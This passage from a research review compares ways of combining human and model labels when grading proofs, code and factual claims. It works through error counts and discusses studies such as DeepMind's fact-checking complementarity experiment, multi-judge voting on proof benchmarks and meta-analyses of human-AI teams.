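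None of these studies asked for a list of errors, and that difference favours judging first. A radiologist who accepts the system's answer has to give up their own, but a grader who has found a bad step in a proof can keep that comment and still accept the critic's comment about another step. The two conflict mainly when the grader has already decided that the proof is sound. Judging first would therefore probably preserve the errors a grader finds on their own, though this is an inference. It is much less certain that the grader would also accept enough of the errors the critic finds.

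Graders who know that a critique is coming may also search less carefully. A researcher could test this by telling only some graders to expect a critique and comparing the two groups' first lists of errors. The radiologists were no slower when they judged first, and the programmers in the code-review experiment saved no time by starting from a machine's review, so having graders judge first may add less time than it seems.

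## Combining human and model labels made separately

People who never see a critic's comments can't copy its mistakes or stop searching because it reported nothing. Developers can therefore have people and models label the same work separately and combine the labels afterwards, which Shah and colleagues call hybridisation. There are three main ways to do it:

- Merge both sets of flags, which is the either rule.
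- Have a model label everything, and send a person only the cases where it is unsure.
- Have two models label everything, and send a person only the cases where they disagree.

### Effects on misses and false flags

To see how the procedures differ, suppose that 100 of 500 steps are flawed and the other 400 are sound. As in the opening section, the person and the model each miss 35% of the errors, and the person wrongly flags 5% of the sound steps while the model wrongly flags 15%.

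The model has low confidence in its labels for 30 of the flawed steps and 60 of the sound ones. Among the rest, it passes 20 flawed steps and flags 20 sound ones. A second model has the same overall error rates. Both models pass 20 of the flawed steps and label 30 differently, and both flag 20 of the sound steps and label 80 differently. The person's mistakes are independent of the models'.

| Procedure | Errors missed (of 100) | False flags (of 400) | Steps a person reads |
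| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 35 | 60 | 0 |
| Person alone | 35 | 20 | 500 |
| Either flags | 12.3 | 77 | 500 |
| Person decides where the model is unsure | 30.5 | 23 | 90 |
| Person decides where two models disagree | 30.5 | 24 | 110 |

Sending selected cases to a person removes most of the model's false flags for a fraction of the reading, but it barely reduces the misses. The number of misses is

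errors the model passes when sure + errors the person misses among the rest,

which here is 20 + 30 × 35% = 30.5. The first term stays at 20 however good the person is.

Errors that both the person and the model miss get through under all three procedures. The two procedures that send only selected cases to a person also miss errors that the person would have caught in the other cases. These two may do a little worse in practice than in the table, because steps that confuse a model are probably harder than average for people too.

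### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the second procedure at Google DeepMind. Their graders checked facts in single sentences rather than steps of reasoning, so any conclusion drawn from the study about grading proofs or code is an inference.

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was the reference label. The model being tested, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, checked each sentence 50 times. Each time, it searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict, so it could range from 50% to 100%.

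The human graders were 475 online workers without special training in fact-checking. Each sentence got 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority decided.

The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the model scored 60.5% and people 71.3%. The middle row of the table below can be calculated from the other two.

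| Sentences | Number | Model right | Human majority right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence 62% or lower | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |
| Confidence above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,346 (82.2%) |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) |

Using the people's verdicts for the 280 uncertain sentences (200 correct) and the model's for the rest (1,513 correct) gives 1,713 correct verdicts, or 89.3%, about 30 more than the model alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of cutoffs below 74% also beat the model alone.

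An appendix gives the human majority's accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. People score below the model overall on either figure. The 89.3% depends only on how people did on the 280 sentences.

The study's main measure is accuracy, which gives equal weight to passing a false sentence and rejecting a true one. The 30-sentence gain could therefore come mostly from fewer misses or mostly from fewer false flags.

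### Showing people evidence or verdicts

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the model could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. It was not obvious that it could, since it did worse than people on those sentences. One group of workers had no help, and nine other groups each saw a different selection of the model's output. The table gives the average accuracy of individual workers, which is lower than that of a majority vote.

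| What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | All 280 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the model's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (calculated) | 69.8% |

People who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts did best when the model was right, but much worse than unaided people when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Showing people only quotations helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the model can find a relevant source and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

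Two other kinds of help, search results without selected quotations and a "debate", avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy. In the debate, people saw one output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. They scored 64.9%, slightly below people with no help, though the difference could be due to chance. The debate was about twice as long as any other kind of help, so some people may have skipped it.

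A critic of mathematical proofs could similarly show the exact statement of a cited theorem or the value of an expression in a test case, and leave the verdict to the person. This study did not test that.

The paper's headline figure of 91.3% comes from a later round in which 264 people saw search results and quotations. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, or about 237, which brings the total correct to roughly 1,750. Jain and colleagues compare the 91.3% with the 89.3% from the first round, when people had no help. But people who had taken part before could join the later round, so the two-point gain mixes the effects of the quotations and practice.

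A third wave of experiments separates them better, because groups with and without help worked at the same time. By then, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Some of that rise may come from weaker workers dropping out, but many workers had also done more fact-checking.

| Who judged the uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
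| --- | --- |
| Nobody (model alone) | 87.7% |
| First round, no help | 89.3% |
| Later round, quotations | 91.3% |
| Third wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Third wave, quotations | 90.5% |
| Third wave, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

With practised raters, the quotations made no real difference, but showing everything lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. About half of the two-point gain appeared without any help. The later round also had more ratings per sentence than the third wave, which makes a majority vote more reliable and may explain some of the rest.

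The fairest evidence that the quotations help is the rise in accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% between separate groups working over the same period. That is about 17 more correct verdicts on 280 sentences, or 0.9 percentage points on the whole set. The benefit will probably shrink for developers who use a fixed group of graders, and they would need to measure it again as the graders improve.

### Errors that the model passes with confidence

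In the DeepMind study, the model was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it labeled with high confidence. The study used only the model's labels for these sentences, so the errors remained. Even perfect human judgment on the other 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

Having people label the confident sentences as well would not fix this by itself. If their mistakes there were independent of the model's, they would correctly label about 103 of the 125 sentences the model got wrong, but they would also disagree with it on about 269 that it got right. Someone would have to settle about 370 disagreements to correct about 100 mistakes, and always accepting the human label would make the labels less accurate overall.

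*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) provides the most direct figures for mathematics. It collected eight votes from a model on whether each proof was free of errors. People then checked 150 proofs from each group in the table.

| "No error" votes | Share of all proofs | People found a substantive error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 30.2% |
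| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 76.4% |

The error rate is four times as high when one vote dissents, so the votes help show which proofs need checking. If a developer had people check every proof with a split vote, those people would read 259 of every 1,000 proofs, and about 162 of those would have a substantive error. But the developer would also accept 423 proofs unread, and about 32 of those would have a substantive error (between 17 and 52, given the paper's margin of error). That count includes only errors people can find, so any errors that both people and models miss would add to it.

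Confidence scores can also be too uniform to be useful. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence matched its actual accuracy more closely than the alternatives tested, but every method gave mostly high scores. If developers send people only the grades below a cautious-sounding cutoff, such as 80%, people may see almost none of them. Developers therefore have to set the cutoff based on the distribution of the particular model's scores.

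Studies of grading student work suggest that people may have to read much more than the 15% of sentences they judged in the DeepMind study. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) tested a system that could automatically score 35–65% of short answers at what they consider expert quality, leaving the rest to teachers. *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) concludes that a model's unfiltered grades were good enough for low-stakes feedback but not for high-stakes decisions, and recommends sending ambiguous cases to experts.

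### When two models disagree

AudioProcessBench uses disagreement between models to decide which solutions people read. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus label every step of 3,872 solutions to questions about sound recordings. If the models disagreed slightly, two people labelled the whole solution separately and a third settled any differences. The team dropped the solution if no two of the three agreed. If the models disagreed a lot, the team first inspected the solution and could discard it for poor quality.

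When the models agreed completely, people read only the random sample of 200 solutions. The two reviewers' agreement with each other was over 95% on error positions and over 85% on error types, and Zhao and colleagues conclude from this that agreement between the models is a reliable signal.

The 95% compares the reviewers with each other, not with the models, so it doesn't measure shared misses. Suppose both models passed an error in 20 of the 200 solutions, and both reviewers spotted all 20. The reviewers would agree perfectly on those solutions, even though both models had mislabelled them.

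The useful figure would be the number of steps that both models passed and both reviewers marked as wrong, which Zhao and colleagues could count from the same 200 reviews. Even if they found none, a sample of 200 can miss a problem that affects up to about 1.5% of solutions.

The two labelling models may miss some of the same errors. Both were told to listen again before reporting a mishearing and to choose "correct" if they were still uncertain. This reduces false flags but makes both models pass the same doubtful steps. Zhao and colleagues also found that several of the stronger critics were worse at judging their own solutions than other models' solutions, which suggests that a model's reasoning and its checking can fail in the same places. The highest-scoring critic, Gemini-3-Flash, is from the same family as one of the labelling models, so shared mistakes may have raised its score.

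Researchers often check flagged work more thoroughly than accepted work. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two of the authors reviewed all 29 cases in which an automatic check had reported an error in a model's proof. They confirmed 26, which gives a good estimate of the check's precision, about 90%. They also read 18 of 371 proofs in a class that the check had not marked as wrong, but that is too few to estimate well how many errors it missed. Even if none of the 18 contained an error, up to about 15% of the 371 still could.

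### Voting among three model judges

A developer can also combine several models without human graders. Grayzel compared two ways of combining the three cheap judges on the 1,000 proofs from IMO-Bench. One method passed a proof if at least two judges passed it, and the other required all three to pass it. He repeated the test on ProofBench, a separate set of 435 expert-graded proofs.

Grayzel calculates "precision" and "recall" with a passed proof as the positive result, whereas for error reports the positive result is a reported error. His high-precision rule passes a proof only if all three judges pass it. One objection is enough to fail the proof, so this is the either rule for errors. The table converts his figures into counts.

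| Rule | IMO-Bench: flawed proofs passed (of 659) | IMO-Bench: sound proofs failed (of 341) | ProofBench: flawed proofs passed (of 341) | ProofBench: sound proofs failed (of 94) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 63 | 64 | 16 | 37 |
| At least two judges pass | 107 | 30 | 21 | 17 |
| All three judges pass | 45 | 76 | 7 | 39 |

Requiring three passes instead of two rejected 62 more flawed proofs on IMO-Bench, but also 46 more sound ones. On ProofBench, it rejected 14 more flawed proofs and 22 more sound ones. Grayzel had predicted that requiring all three passes would agree with the experts most often on 600 proofs he had set aside, but it did not. He recommends it only where passing a flawed proof would do serious harm.

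The judges' misses overlapped heavily. On IMO-Bench, all three judges passed 45 of the same flawed proofs, compared with about 3 expected if their misses were independent. Rounding on the judges' scale may explain 32 of those, but the other 13 are over four times the number expected. Under the strict rule, removing the third judge, Gemma-4-31B, changed the verdict on only one of the 1,000 proofs.

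A single run of GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts on an average of 85.1% of a 200-proof sample. Agreement rose to 88.8% when a proof had to pass three of its runs, and to an average of 90.2% when it had to pass each of the three different judges. Most of the improvement over a single GPT-OSS-120B run therefore came from removing random mistakes, which doesn't require a different model.

A second model can replace a person for catching mistakes like these, and it is far cheaper. Grayzel's three judges cost $1.73 for 200 proofs. But a second model is a poor replacement where models share a weakness. Grayzel's study used the expert's grade as the reference, so it can't show what a person would have added to the vote. Shi and colleagues' results on AI safety questions allow a rough comparison. If someone could always pick the right answer whenever either grader had it, a person and a model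 would together score 78.1–79.1%, and two models would score 74.9%.

That advantage of three to four points is an upper limit on what a person adds over a second model there, since nobody can always pick the right answer. It also varies by subject. People were often right where the model was wrong on questions about deceptive AI behaviour, and the reverse was common on questions about bias and fairness.

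### Wider evidence on people working with AI

In most experiments, human–AI teams don't achieve what these procedures aim for. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

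The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, teams beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, teams fell 0.54 below it. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

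Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, experts who grade proofs should gain more from a critic than contractors who review code. The results for teams of people and CriticGPT fit this only partly. The teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, but they did remove some of its false alarms.

In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The average loss is therefore better evidence about showing people a critic's comments than about combining separate labels. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but with so few experiments this could easily be chance.

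In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They included 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone.

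Teams did relatively better when people and AI divided the work, which gives some support to sending each case to the more suitable grader. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test.
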